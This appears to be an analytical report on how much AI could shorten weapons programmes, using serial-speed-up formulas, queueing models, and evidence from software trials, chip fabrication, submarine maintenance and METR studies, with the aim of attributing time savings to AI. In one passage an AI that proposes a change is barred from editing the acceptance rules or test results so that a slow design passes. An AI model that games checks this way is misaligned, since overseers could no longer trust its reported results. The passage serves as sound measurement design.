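Suppose design work takes half as long as before. If the probability of that is 0.9 on the intelligence view and 0.8 on the physical view, the ratio is about 1.1, so the observation barely changes the odds between the two views, however impressive the new design tools are. Combining several observations takes more care, because they may share a cause.

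### Predictions over two and five years

Each period below starts when arms makers can buy AI that designs, plans and supervises as well as good human staff, and applies if plants have enough orders to stay busy. Most of the numbers are thresholds that fit a view's premises, and people who hold that view might choose others.

| Measure | Intelligence binds | Physical throughput binds | Organisations bind |
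|---|---|---|---|
| Design-to-first-article time | 2 years: down by half. 5 years: down by three quarters | 2 years: down by a quarter, because tooling takes as long as before. 5 years: little further change | 2 years: down by half at a few new firms, unchanged elsewhere. 5 years: older firms begin to catch up |
| Test failures | 2 years: fewer per design. 5 years: fewer still, and fewer tests needed | 2 years: about as many per design, with longer queues for test ranges. 5 years: the same, unless new ranges open | 2 years: fewer per design, but as many required tests. 5 years: fewer tests only where officials change the rules |
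| Factory ramp duration | 2 years: slightly shorter. 5 years: under a year for new plants | 2 years: unchanged. 5 years: still several years | 2 years: unchanged. 5 years: shorter where permits and contracts move faster |
| Robotic task coverage | 2 years: still low. 5 years: above half in new plants | 2 years: still low. 5 years: still low, with robots themselves scarce | 2 years: still low. 5 years: high in a few new plants, low in old ones |
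| Output per unit of installed capital | 2 years: up by half. 5 years: up fivefold or more for Forethought, by less than half for Binder | 2 years: up by less than a fifth. 5 years: less than double | 2 years: flat at most plants. 5 years: a wide gap between the best plants and the rest |
| Price of machine tools | 2 years: up sharply. 5 years: falling, as toolmakers expand | 2 years: up sharply. 5 years: still high | 2 years: little change. 5 years: rising slowly |

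Everyone expects faster design. Even Lavelle imagines AGI drafting plans and running simulations very quickly. The full time from design to first article distinguishes the views somewhat better than design time alone, because it includes tooling and inspection.

Low robotic task coverage after two years would be just as uninformative, because Binder's model starts with almost no robots and Davidson and Hadshar's first stage relies on human workers. The views differ by the fifth year. Binder's model has about 20 million robots by year four, so a missile industry that still did nearly everything by hand in year five would be evidence against it.

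Binder and the view that physical throughput is the constraint both predict a sharp rise in machine-tool prices in the first two years, so an early rise would not distinguish between them. It would mainly count against the organisational view, on which most firms would still be deciding what to buy. The price in year five is more useful for separating the first two views, because the shortage should be easing by then if toolmakers can expand as fast as Binder's model implies. A large arms order could also raise prices without AI, so the comparison has to allow for orders.

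Output per unit of installed capital is the sharpest test of Forethought's claim, because a tenfold rise within a few years would have to come largely from existing plants. Binder's calculation does not depend on such a rise. With free labour, moving every plant to wartime hours raises his growth rate from 0.61 to 0.85 a year, equivalent to at most about 40 percent more output from the same equipment. A flat result would therefore greatly weaken Forethought's argument but barely affect Binder's. The test works only at plants that were already running at capacity and still make the same product. Otherwise a new contract, or a switch to simpler missiles, could produce the same increase.

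Total output alone is a poor guide to AI's effect. The Pentagon plans to more than triple PAC-3 MSE production by 2030 through long contracts and new factories, so reaching that target would not by itself show that AI had helped. Large numbers of cheap drones would also be hard to interpret, because Lacey expects American industry to build them with the technology it already has.

Comparing firms is the best way to distinguish the organisational view from the others. If intelligence is the main limit on speed, plants that buy the same AI should all improve. If organisation is the main limit, a new firm with few old procedures should pull well ahead of an established one with similar machines. But new firms tend to choose easier products, so comparing a drone start-up with a maker of ballistic missiles would be misleading.

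### Where the views are too loose to test

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how hard a particular technology is to build. It proposes that forecasters define one technology concretely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed. Nobody has yet done this for a missile, which weakens all three views.

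The intelligence view has no agreed starting date. Binder's forecast begins with AGI, which he expects at an unknown date, so a supporter can explain any disappointing year by saying AGI hasn't arrived. Naming the required abilities in advance would fix this, if they were ones an outsider could check, such as planning a production line without human correction. Davidson and Hadshar's "few years" also needs an end date.

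Lavelle thinks that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks, but also that factories and test ranges will hold it back. He doesn't say by how much, so a missile that took three years instead of twelve could fit either statement. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of nine objections to very fast growth, already listed physical bottlenecks among the key open questions. A specific limit would make his view testable, for example a prediction that existing plants won't double their output of the same missile within five years.

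The organisational view is the hardest to test because Kapoor and colleagues expect organisational change to matter more than AI capabilities but don't give a rate for either. They can credit institutional reform if missile production speeds up and blame failed reform if it stays slow. A fair test would take plants with similar machines and the same AI, relax the approval rules for some, and compare how long each group takes to deliver accepted missiles.

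## Time saved on a task and time saved on the whole programme

A firm that claims AI has made its engineering ten times faster may be measuring work hours, task time or elapsed time. *Work hours* are the hours that people or computers spend on a job. *Task time* is the calendar time from the start of one task to its end, including any waiting. *Elapsed time* is the time from the stated start of a programme to its stated finish. A state that wants weapons quickly cares mostly about elapsed time.

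Saving a lot of time on one task may barely shorten the whole programme. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for the peer review of scientific papers. A referee spends about six hours on a review, but the process takes about 17 weeks. A tool that did most of the referee's reading would save most of the six hours, but the paper would still sit for weeks before the referee opened it. If the scientists had started their next experiment in the meantime, even a much faster review might not end their project sooner.

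### The serial formula

Suppose the stages of a programme follow one another without overlapping, and AI speeds up only one of them. Let T be the total time, f the share of it that this stage takes, and s the number of times faster the stage becomes. (In this formula s is a speed-up, not an elasticity.) The other stages still take (1 − f)T. The accelerated stage used to take fT and now takes fT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole programme:

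S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI.

Take an illustrative programme of 144 months, close to the average for major US weapons, with 36 months of design. Here f is 0.25. If design becomes ten times faster it takes 3.6 months, so the programme takes about 112 months, a 1.3-fold gain. Making design instant would save less than four months more. The result depends much more on f than on s:

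| Share of time in the accelerated stage | Months left if it runs twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 126 | 112 | 108 |
| 50% | 108 | 79 | 72 |
| 75% | 90 | 47 | 36 |

To cut the programme from twelve years to three this way, AI would have to take over the work that fills nine of those years and do it instantly.

The formula is algebraically the same as the constant-elasticity function with an elasticity of 0.5 and f as the weight on intelligence, so anyone who uses it assumes that thinking and physical work are complements.

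The share f has to be a share of elapsed time, but people often measure effort instead. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on AI in computer systems research, surveyed 31 PhD students, who put algorithm design at 21.5 percent of their research effort and evaluation at 20.1 percent. Eliminating the effort spent on both would cut the total by a factor of 1.7, but a student who spends months waiting for comments might still finish only a little sooner.

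AI may also speed up many stages at once. The new total is then the sum of each stage's old time divided by its speed-up. If every stage of the 144-month programme ran 1.5 times as fast, the total would fall to 96 months, a bigger saving than instant design would give. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, does this calculation for a custom chip, from specification to a tested device. In the middle scenario, design becomes four times as fast, checking twice as fast, and the remaining stages between 1.03 and 1.25 times as fast, which makes the whole project 1.47 times as fast. Wang made up the speed-ups and each stage's share of the time to show how the calculation works, so 1.47 isn't a forecast.

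### Eight times the code

In AI research, a large gain on one task has produced a smaller gain overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimated how much more research might get done if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and coding combines with their other work as in the Cobb-Douglas function, each researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because some of the new code is wordy or barely useful. Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. A rough allowance for this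 reduces the 2.8-fold gain per researcher to a 1.8-fold gain for the research programme. Anthropic's own estimate in April 2026 was "well short of" a doubling.

Kwa gives this as a personal opinion that some METR colleagues reject, and the last step is especially uncertain. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the gain its staff had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and expects that speeding up labour fortyfold would much more than double progress.

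Kwa's calculation also shows where the serial formula can fail. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, and coding had taken half the time, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that the researchers changed the mix of their work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a similar point, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use extra capacity to do more in the same time instead of finishing sooner. A missile firm might compare fifty designs where it once compared five, and end up with a better missile but no earlier. But the firm has less freedom than a software lab to change the mix of its work, because extra designs don't replace flight tests.

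### Overlap and the critical path

Real programmes also run many steps in parallel. Suppose another team spends the first 30 of the 36 months of design building a test stand, and work on the prototype can't start until both are finished. The programme still takes 144 months. If design shrinks to 3.6 months, the prototype has to wait for the stand until month 30, and the programme takes 138 months. Making design ten times faster therefore saves six months, rather than the 32 calculated with the serial formula.

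Savings on parallel steps can't simply be added together either. Halving the time to build the stand saves nothing by itself, because design takes longer. Combined with the faster design, halving it brings the prototype forward to month 15, a saving of 21 months.

AI could also shorten a programme by letting stages overlap. If it produced dependable early drawings, toolmakers could start before the design was complete, and the programme would finish sooner even if nobody worked fewer hours. Engineers also return to design work after each failed test. This redesign usually lies on the critical path, so the 36 months in the example should include it. A programme with many failures may therefore gain more from fast design than its original schedule suggests.

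For these reasons Wang argues that a serious evaluation has to record when every task starts and finishes and which tasks depend on which. With those records, an analyst can find the critical path before and after AI is introduced, which a list of software running times would not allow.

### How faster design can lengthen a queue

The serial formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before. They may take longer if faster designers send them more work.

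Consider one test range that handles one test at a time. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and the length of a test varies a good deal. If the range is busy for a fraction u of the time, then

average wait = u/(1 − u) × average length of a test

When the range is in use 80 percent of the time, the wait is 0.8/0.2, or four test lengths. At 96 percent, it is 0.96/0.04, or 24 test lengths. If a test takes five days on average, running a fifth more tests therefore lengthens the wait from 20 days to 120. The range's spare time, which absorbs long tests and rushes of requests, falls from 20 percent to 4 percent.

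Ranges book slots in advance, which makes arrivals less random and real waits shorter, though bad weather and failed tests disrupt the schedule. Variation in test length matters less for the comparison, because if every test took exactly five days, both waits would be half as long and their ratio would still be six.

Suppose AI cuts a redesign from 60 days to 6. If the teams that use the range respond by sending it a fifth more designs, each design takes 54 fewer days to produce but waits 100 days longer in the queue. A team that needs the result of its last test before it can design again won't overload the range in this way, because waiting for results limits how many designs it can send. The risk is greater if faster design leads teams to test many variants or brings new programmes to the same range.

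Beyond 100 percent, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Wang writes the condition for avoiding this as

λqC/m < 1

where λ is the number of new designs per month, q the fraction that engineers send for testing, C the average test time in months and m the number of ranges. If AI triples the number of designs, engineers have to send a third of the former fraction just to keep the load where it was. Wang suggests cheap early checks for choosing which designs to send, as long as they don't replace a compulsory final test.

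Something like this has happened in software security. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let partners search important software for flaws with its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that several partners now find flaws more than ten times as fast. Anthropic had also reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them by late May. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

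The May count came well within the 90 days that maintainers normally get. But *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts nearly 12,000 new findings between September and November and only 15 more fixes, bringing the totals to 37,966 findings and 217 recorded fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that part of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and that the public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products. Companies do seem to repair their own code faster. Anthropic says they used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the length of the queue depended partly on who had to fix the flaws, which fits the view that organisations set the pace.

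### Stopping the clock at acceptance

The choice of when to stop timing is therefore important. Wang proposes a measure called *time to accepted change*. The clock starts when engineers have both a request for a change and a fixed set of rules for accepting it. It stops when the changed design first satisfies every rule.

Three conditions make this stricter than waiting for a test to pass. The AI that proposes the change can't edit the rules or the test results, so it can't make a slow chip pass by relaxing the speed requirement. The evidence must come from the current version of the design, so a timing report on the old layout doesn't count. And changes that are never accepted stay in the statistics, because leaving them out would make the workflow look faster than it is.

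Wang's example is a small buffer that passes data between two parts of a chip. An assistant adds a stage to the buffer to remove a delay, and the original tests pass. But if the receiving side stalls, a badly made buffer may accept data it has no room to store. A short test without stalls won't reveal this flaw, and neither will new tests the assistant wrote from the same misunderstanding that caused it.

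When engineers change a design, how much of the earlier checking remains valid can matter more than how quickly they made the change. In an invented example, Wang assigns 20 units of time to design, 10 to coordination and 70 to checking. Making design 20 times faster reduces the total from 100 to 81. If engineers can also keep three quarters of the old checks, which takes 4 units of record-keeping, the total falls to 32.5. If the change affects everything, they have to repeat all the checks, the record-keeping is wasted and the total is 85.

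The paper is analytical and reports no measured speed-up, for chips or anything else, but its measure would apply fairly well to missiles. For a new fin, the measured time would end when the Army accepted the missile fitted with it, and would depend heavily on how many of the old flight tests still counted.

### Fast masks and slow wafers

Chip production has one of the widest gaps between a computing step and the physical step it serves. Factories print circuits by shining light through patterned masks. Light spreads at such small scales, so computers must calculate distorted mask shapes that will print the right pattern. NVIDIA (2024) reports that its software, in tests with the chipmaker TSMC and the design-software firm Synopsys, made this calculation 45 times faster for curved mask shapes and nearly 60 times faster for straight-edged ones. A set of masks can take 30 million hours of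 processor time, so the software saves a lot of computing.

The wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, still have to go through the factory. Wang cites industry figures from 2021 that put this at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Ishimaru, of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, says an advanced wafer takes nearly six months and the whole path from concept to shipment takes about three years. If calculating the masks took 30 days, a 45-fold speed-up would cut that to 16 hours, saving about a month of the three years. Even if everything except fabrication were instant, the path would still take nearly six months, about a sixth of the current time. Few chips work first time, so many projects have to wait for more than one batch.

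Fabrication time depends on more than physics. Rapidus promises to make its most advanced chips in 50 days, against a typical 120, and to fill urgent orders in 15 (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). The main change is physical, since its machines process wafers one at a time instead of in batches. Rapidus also feeds data on each wafer to AI models and expects this to shorten the time further, according to Tom's Hardware. These times are still promises, as the company plans mass production for 2027. But if urgent wafers can get through the same plant in 15 days, ordinary ones probably spend much of their 50 days waiting.

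Customers may have to wait before fabrication starts. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* cites unnamed sources who say the lead time for TSMC's most advanced process may soon reach six quarters. A customer who finishes a design a month early won't get chips any sooner if the factory slot is a year away.

### Thinking and physical work in a biomedical project

Hebenstreit and colleagues separate cognitive from physical work more explicitly than most. They divide biomedical research into nine tasks and class eight as cognitive, from reading the literature to publishing, and only one, carrying out the experiments, as physical. The 20 reported speed-ups they collected from 16 publications clustered at two levels, so they modelled two cases. In the first, current AI makes both kinds of work about twice as fast. In the second, future AI makes cognitive tasks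 up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster.

They apply these factors to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the 12 physical months are spent on biological processes, such as cell growth, that cannot be sped up.

| Case | Cognitive (months) | Physical, compressible | Physical, fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
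| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Both twice as fast | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Only cognitive work, 100 times faster | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Only physical work, 25 times faster | 24 | 0.4 | 3 | 27.4 |
| Both at the upper estimates | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 |

Extremely fast thinking alone makes the project three times faster. Adding fast laboratory work raises that to ten times. The project can never be more than twelve times faster, because three months of it cannot be shortened.

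The upper estimates come from the best results on narrow tasks. One robot chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, partly by handling 16 samples at once. This raises the number of experiments per week but doesn't make each one much shorter, so it helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as missile flight tests often do. Hebenstreit and colleagues also count publication as cognitive work, although most of the 17 weeks of peer review is waiting.

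Eight senior researchers assessed the estimates. Seven thought the upper figure was too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought it was too high for generating hypotheses. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but their own projects had a similar balance, with 73 percent of the time spent on cognitive tasks.

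Thinking may take up a very different share of a missile programme. If it took up two thirds of the 144 months, as in the hypothetical biomedical project, making the thinking 100 times faster would cut the programme to about 49 months. If it took up a quarter, the programme would still last about 108 months. People who disagree about how much AI will shorten weapons programmes may be disagreeing about this share. A task-by-task schedule from one recent programme would do more to settle the question than another measurement of how fast AI can design.

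### Removing a stage instead of speeding it up

The serial formula changes how long each stage takes but keeps every stage, whereas AI may remove some, for instance by replacing a flight test with a simulation. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that they left this out. Replacing experiments with simulations, or using AI to choose fewer experiments, could shorten even the three months that they treat as fixed in their model.

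The PrSM missile's first six flights were four or five months apart on average. If the flights were on the critical path, replacing two of them with simulation might have saved the programme about nine months.

AI could also reduce the need to repeat work. Wang expresses the expected delivery time as the time for a first pass plus, for each possible problem, its probability multiplied by the delay it would cause. Suppose a missile has a 40 percent chance of a fault that would delay it by 18 months, which adds 7.2 months to the expected delivery time. An extra check that takes two months and halves the risk would save 3.6 months on average. The programme would be 1.6 months shorter on average, but an analyst who timed only the steps would record a two-month slowdown.

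The best evidence that AI had removed a stage would be an approved test plan that required fewer flights than the plan for a comparable earlier missile, if officials said AI-based simulation was the reason. Proposals to drop tests are weaker evidence. Wang describes an exploratory study at the chipmaker NXP that proposed removing 42 to 74 percent of the test items for some chips, but warns that this would not necessarily cut test time by the same percentage and does not guarantee quality.

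Analysts would also have to track how often the missiles fail in service. If more of them failed, the programme would have moved fault-finding to a later stage, where repairs take longer. If the dropped test flights had been holding up the programme, its elapsed time should fall by roughly as much as those flights used to take. A government in a hurry can also shorten the schedule by waiving a test, with no AI involved.

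## When a saving can be credited to AI

A firm can truthfully announce that its engineers used AI on a missile and that this missile took less time than the last one, even if AI saved no time. The missile could have taken less time because the Army waived two flight tests.

An *AI-attributed saving* is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise:

AI-attributed saving = time the same work would have taken without AI − time it took with AI

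A firm can measure how long a project took with AI, but it has to estimate how long the same project would have taken without it, because it did the work only once. People often use the time the last product took as that estimate, which can be badly wrong.

Suppose a firm took 30 months to get its last rocket motor from the start of design to an accepted first article, and 18 months to do the same for a new motor using AI. The new motor also reuses the old casing, and the firm paid for a second shift. If those two changes alone would have cut the time to 20 months, AI saved two months, not twelve. If they would have cut it to 16, AI added two months, even though the new motor was finished a year faster than the old one.

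### Other reasons a project can finish sooner

Most of the rival causes leave records that an outsider could ask to see:

| Cause | How it shortens the work | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| More money | Pays for extra machines, early orders and spare parts | Monthly spending |
| 3D printing | Makes a part without waiting for tooling or a casting | The production method of each slow part |
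| Simpler product | Needs fewer parts and fewer tests | Parts lists and requirements |
| Smaller team | Needs fewer meetings and approvals | Staff lists and sign-offs |
| Waived requirements | Remove a test or an inspection | Waivers and approved test plans |
| Reused designs | Carry over earlier design and testing | The share of parts that are new |
| Overtime | Fits more work into each week | Timesheets |

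AI can also save time through these causes. It might design the printed part, or let five engineers do work that used to take twenty. Suppose 3D printing alone would save four months, AI alone would save one, and the two together save eight. If the firm would have bought the printer anyway, AI saved four months. If the firm bought the printer only because AI could design for it, all eight months depend on AI. Calculating AI's saving therefore requires specifying what the firm would have done without it.

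### Why submarine maintenance delays fell

The US Navy has cut its submarine maintenance delays while introducing AI in some of the same shipyards. Navy leaders said in November that delays totaled 1,400 days in fiscal year 2024, 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026 to date (Gossrow, 2026, *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*).

Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs submarine programmes, credited three years of building up stocks of spare parts, which kept repairs going when problems arose. He also pointed to supplier certification, which now takes up to 60 percent less time in some areas, and to simpler contracts. Some suppliers that used to get hundreds of contracts now get a handful. None of these reforms depends on AI, but Gaucher ordered some of them, so his account isn't independent evidence either.

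The timing suggests that AI did little to cause the fall in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) announced the main AI system, Ship OS, on 9 December 2025, so only trials could have helped before then. Ship OS uses Palantir software to collect data from shipyards and suppliers and find bottlenecks. *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) reports trials that year at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard and at Electric Boat, a private builder, and The Maritime Executive adds the Newport News yard.

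Those trials' results are for single tasks. According to the U.S. Navy, schedule planning at Electric Boat fell from 160 hours of manual work, or four weeks for one planner, to under 10 minutes, and reviews of materials at Portsmouth fell from weeks to under an hour. A faster materials review would return a submarine sooner only if the review was delaying a repair that held up the boat.

Some of the improvement may be a recovery from a bad year. GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Costly Attack Submarine Maintenance Challenges* (2026) estimates that the attack submarine fleet lost more than 15,000 operational days to maintenance delays and idle time between fiscal 2016 and 2025. The trade magazine WorkBoat, citing GAO's findings, puts delays at the Navy's own shipyards at 6,494 days, or about 650 a year. If the Navy counted its 1,400 days the same way, delays in 2024 were more than twice the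 average and would probably have fallen somewhat without any reform. The Navy's total may also include private yards, so the comparison is rough.

A delay also depends on the plan it is measured against. An overhaul that takes 24 months is six months late against a plan of 18 months but two months late against a revised plan of 22. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) compared surface-ship overhauls with the standard plan for each class of ship and with the Navy's first and last schedules for each job. Gossrow describes two submarines, *John Warner* and *Illinois*, as behind their original schedules but ahead of their adjusted ones. To interpret the fall from 1,400 days to 500, an outsider would need to know which schedule the Navy used and whether it used the same kind every year. The Navy also waived one new submarine's formal maintenance period and did the work at the pier instead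 of in a dry dock.

Hours spent building submarines rose from 22 million to nearly 29 million over the past year. This can't directly explain the shorter maintenance delays, because the figure is for construction. It also measures labour, not output. A third more hours means more workers or more overtime, which fits the $5 billion that the government is investing in the submarine industry. If AI were saving labour, we would expect each finished section of hull to take fewer hours. Fewer design changes could also have that effect, and *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026) reports that Gaucher has halted most changes to the design of the current class of attack submarine.

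To isolate AI's part in maintenance, an analyst would need each submarine's original and revised schedules, actual dates, amount of work, overtime and the reason for each lost day. She would also need to know when each yard actually started using the software. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that Ship OS will go to three of the Navy's own four yards. Suppose the average delay fell from 100 days to 50 at those three and from 100 to 60 at the fourth. The spare parts and simpler contracts reached all four yards, so the analyst would credit AI with about 10 of the 50 days.

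But only six submarines finished a full scheduled maintenance period in the past twelve months, so the result could easily be luck. The delay from one cracked pipe could outweigh a 10-day saving. Individual repairs would give far more data, if the yards recorded how long each one waited for a materials review and whether that wait delayed the submarine.

### Why asking engineers is not enough

People can be wrong about whether AI saved them time, even though asking them is the easiest way to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the evaluation group METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task.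 The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed the cut had been 20 percent.

AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the misjudgement of about 40 percentage points is still relevant, because it concerns how well people can estimate how long a job would have taken without AI.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, it reported that AI cut task time by 18 percent for ten programmers from the original trial and by 4 percent for 47 new ones, though both estimates were compatible with no effect (METR, 2026). METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned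 to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

Surveys give much larger gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgement.

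Gains in speed and value can differ even if everyone answers accurately, because people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks faster. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and changes to a program, which take five hours each. She finishes four documents and 0.8 of a change. When AI cuts the time for a change to one hour, she finishes four of each.

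She is 1.67 times as fast if we measure her old day's work, which would take 4.8 hours with AI. She looks three times as fast if we instead measure her new day's work, which would take 24 hours without AI. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times changes, it has risen by a factor of 2.24. A missile engineer could overstate the saving in the same way by counting forty simulations that nobody would have run by hand. A saving in elapsed time should be measured against how long the firm would have taken to get an equally good missile accepted without AI.

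*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which nobody had to give up AI. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight working hours to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared a newer AI with an older one, so it doesn't measure the total saving over using no AI. A weapons firm could run the same kind of test even if its engineers always used AI.

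### The materials study that MIT disowned

All of these trials concern software. In November 2024 a PhD student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which seemed to offer strong evidence about physical research. It described an unnamed US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, teams with an AI tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations than teams without it. The journal *Nature* and others covered the paper.

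MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists whom the paper had acknowledged, said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT did not publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy.

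The paper described a good comparison, between teams with and without AI in the same company, but the comparison shows nothing if the data are unreliable. MIT's decision isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials research. It is only a reason for anyone who became more optimistic because of the paper to return to their earlier view.

### Study designs that could work

*Random assignment* is the best way to rule out other causes of a saving. A firm could draw lots to decide which engineering teams use AI, then time each job until it passes the same acceptance check. On average, the two groups would have equal budgets, equally hard jobs and equal overtime. The firm would need many similar jobs, teams that stick to their assignment, and enough test slots that faster work by one group doesn't make the other wait longer.

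The number of jobs needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the natural logarithm of the speed-up and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of job times. A sample of this size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. If σ is 0.5, about two thirds of jobs take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time, and the firm needs about 80 jobs with AI and 80 without to detect a 20 percent cut in time. It needs more if it assigns AI to whole teams rather than to individual jobs, because jobs done by the same team tend to resemble each other.

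Comparing a group of projects that uses AI with one that doesn't is feasible for brackets or test fixtures, but not for missiles. With the same spread in completion times, detecting even a halving of the time would take eight or nine programmes in each group, and no government will forbid AI on eight missile programmes for a decade.

Plants rarely get a new tool on the same day. This *staggered rollout* lets researchers compare changes at plants that get the tool early with changes at plants that get it later or not at all. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) made this comparison for AI coding tools at 718 companies. AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 30 percent, but the study found no clear rise in completed software work and could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. This was partly because the code took longer to review and needed more revisions.

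The method needs records from before the rollout, and it assumes that early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways without the tool. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the time companies spend on legal and security checks varies widely, for reasons that have little to do with their growth. In arms production, officials may send a tool first to the plant in the worst trouble, which might have recovered anyway. Drawing lots to decide which plants get the tool first would prevent this.

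The Navy has a chance to do so, because Palantir aims to bring Ship OS to 100 suppliers under a two-year contract. Breaking Defense reports that Palantir's pay will depend heavily on results, such as cutting the delivery time of a particular valve from 12 months to 10. Without a comparison group, the Navy couldn't tell whether such a saving came from Ship OS or from something else, such as a supplier adding a second shift. With σ at 0.5 and one delivery per supplier, detecting a saving of that size would take about 120 suppliers in each group. If the Navy compared each supplier with its own past deliveries and this reduced σ to 0.3, it would need only about 43 in each group, so 100 suppliers would be enough.

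*Matched product pairs* suit firms with fewer products. A firm might develop fin motors for two similar missiles at the same time and flip a coin to decide which team uses AI. The two products must have the same requirements, tests and suppliers, and the firm has to choose the pair before it knows how either turns out. One pair could differ by chance, but if AI made no difference, the team with AI would be faster in all of five pairs only about 3 percent of the time.

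*Removing the tool* for a period allows a comparison of the same people working on the same products with and without AI. METR suggests something similar for its surveys, in which some workers would actually lose AI access for a month. Engineers who are out of practice may take longer without AI than if they had never used it, which would exaggerate the saving. Work that AI finished before the removal would make the saving look smaller. A government short of missiles is unlikely to agree to a planned removal, but outages and security bans may allow the same comparison if the plant keeps good records.

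For weapons programmes, the staggered rollout is the most realistic choice, followed by random assignment of small engineering jobs. Neither method can measure the time saved on a whole new missile. To estimate that, analysts would have to enter the savings measured on individual jobs into a dated schedule and recalculate the critical path.

### What a company would have to disclose

Companies usually publish much less than this. MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics, Anduril to Accelerate American Shipbuilding with Robotics, AI* (October 2026) reported that Gecko's technology had cut inspection times for forged parts by up to 90 percent, which is the best case. To check the claim, an outsider would need the average reduction across all the parts, the previous inspection method, and the dates the finished parts left the plant, because the parts may not have left any earlier.

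More generally, a company would have to say when it started and stopped timing the work, how it estimated the time the work would have taken without AI, and when each team began using which AI. It would have to include projects that failed or ran late. It would also need to release spending records, timesheets and waivers, which could show other causes of the saving, and the number of units that failed inspection or broke down later.

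Weapons makers will refuse to publish some of this for security reasons, but they could show it to an outside auditor. METR did a similar check on Anthropic between August and October 2026. It reviewed internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, although other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

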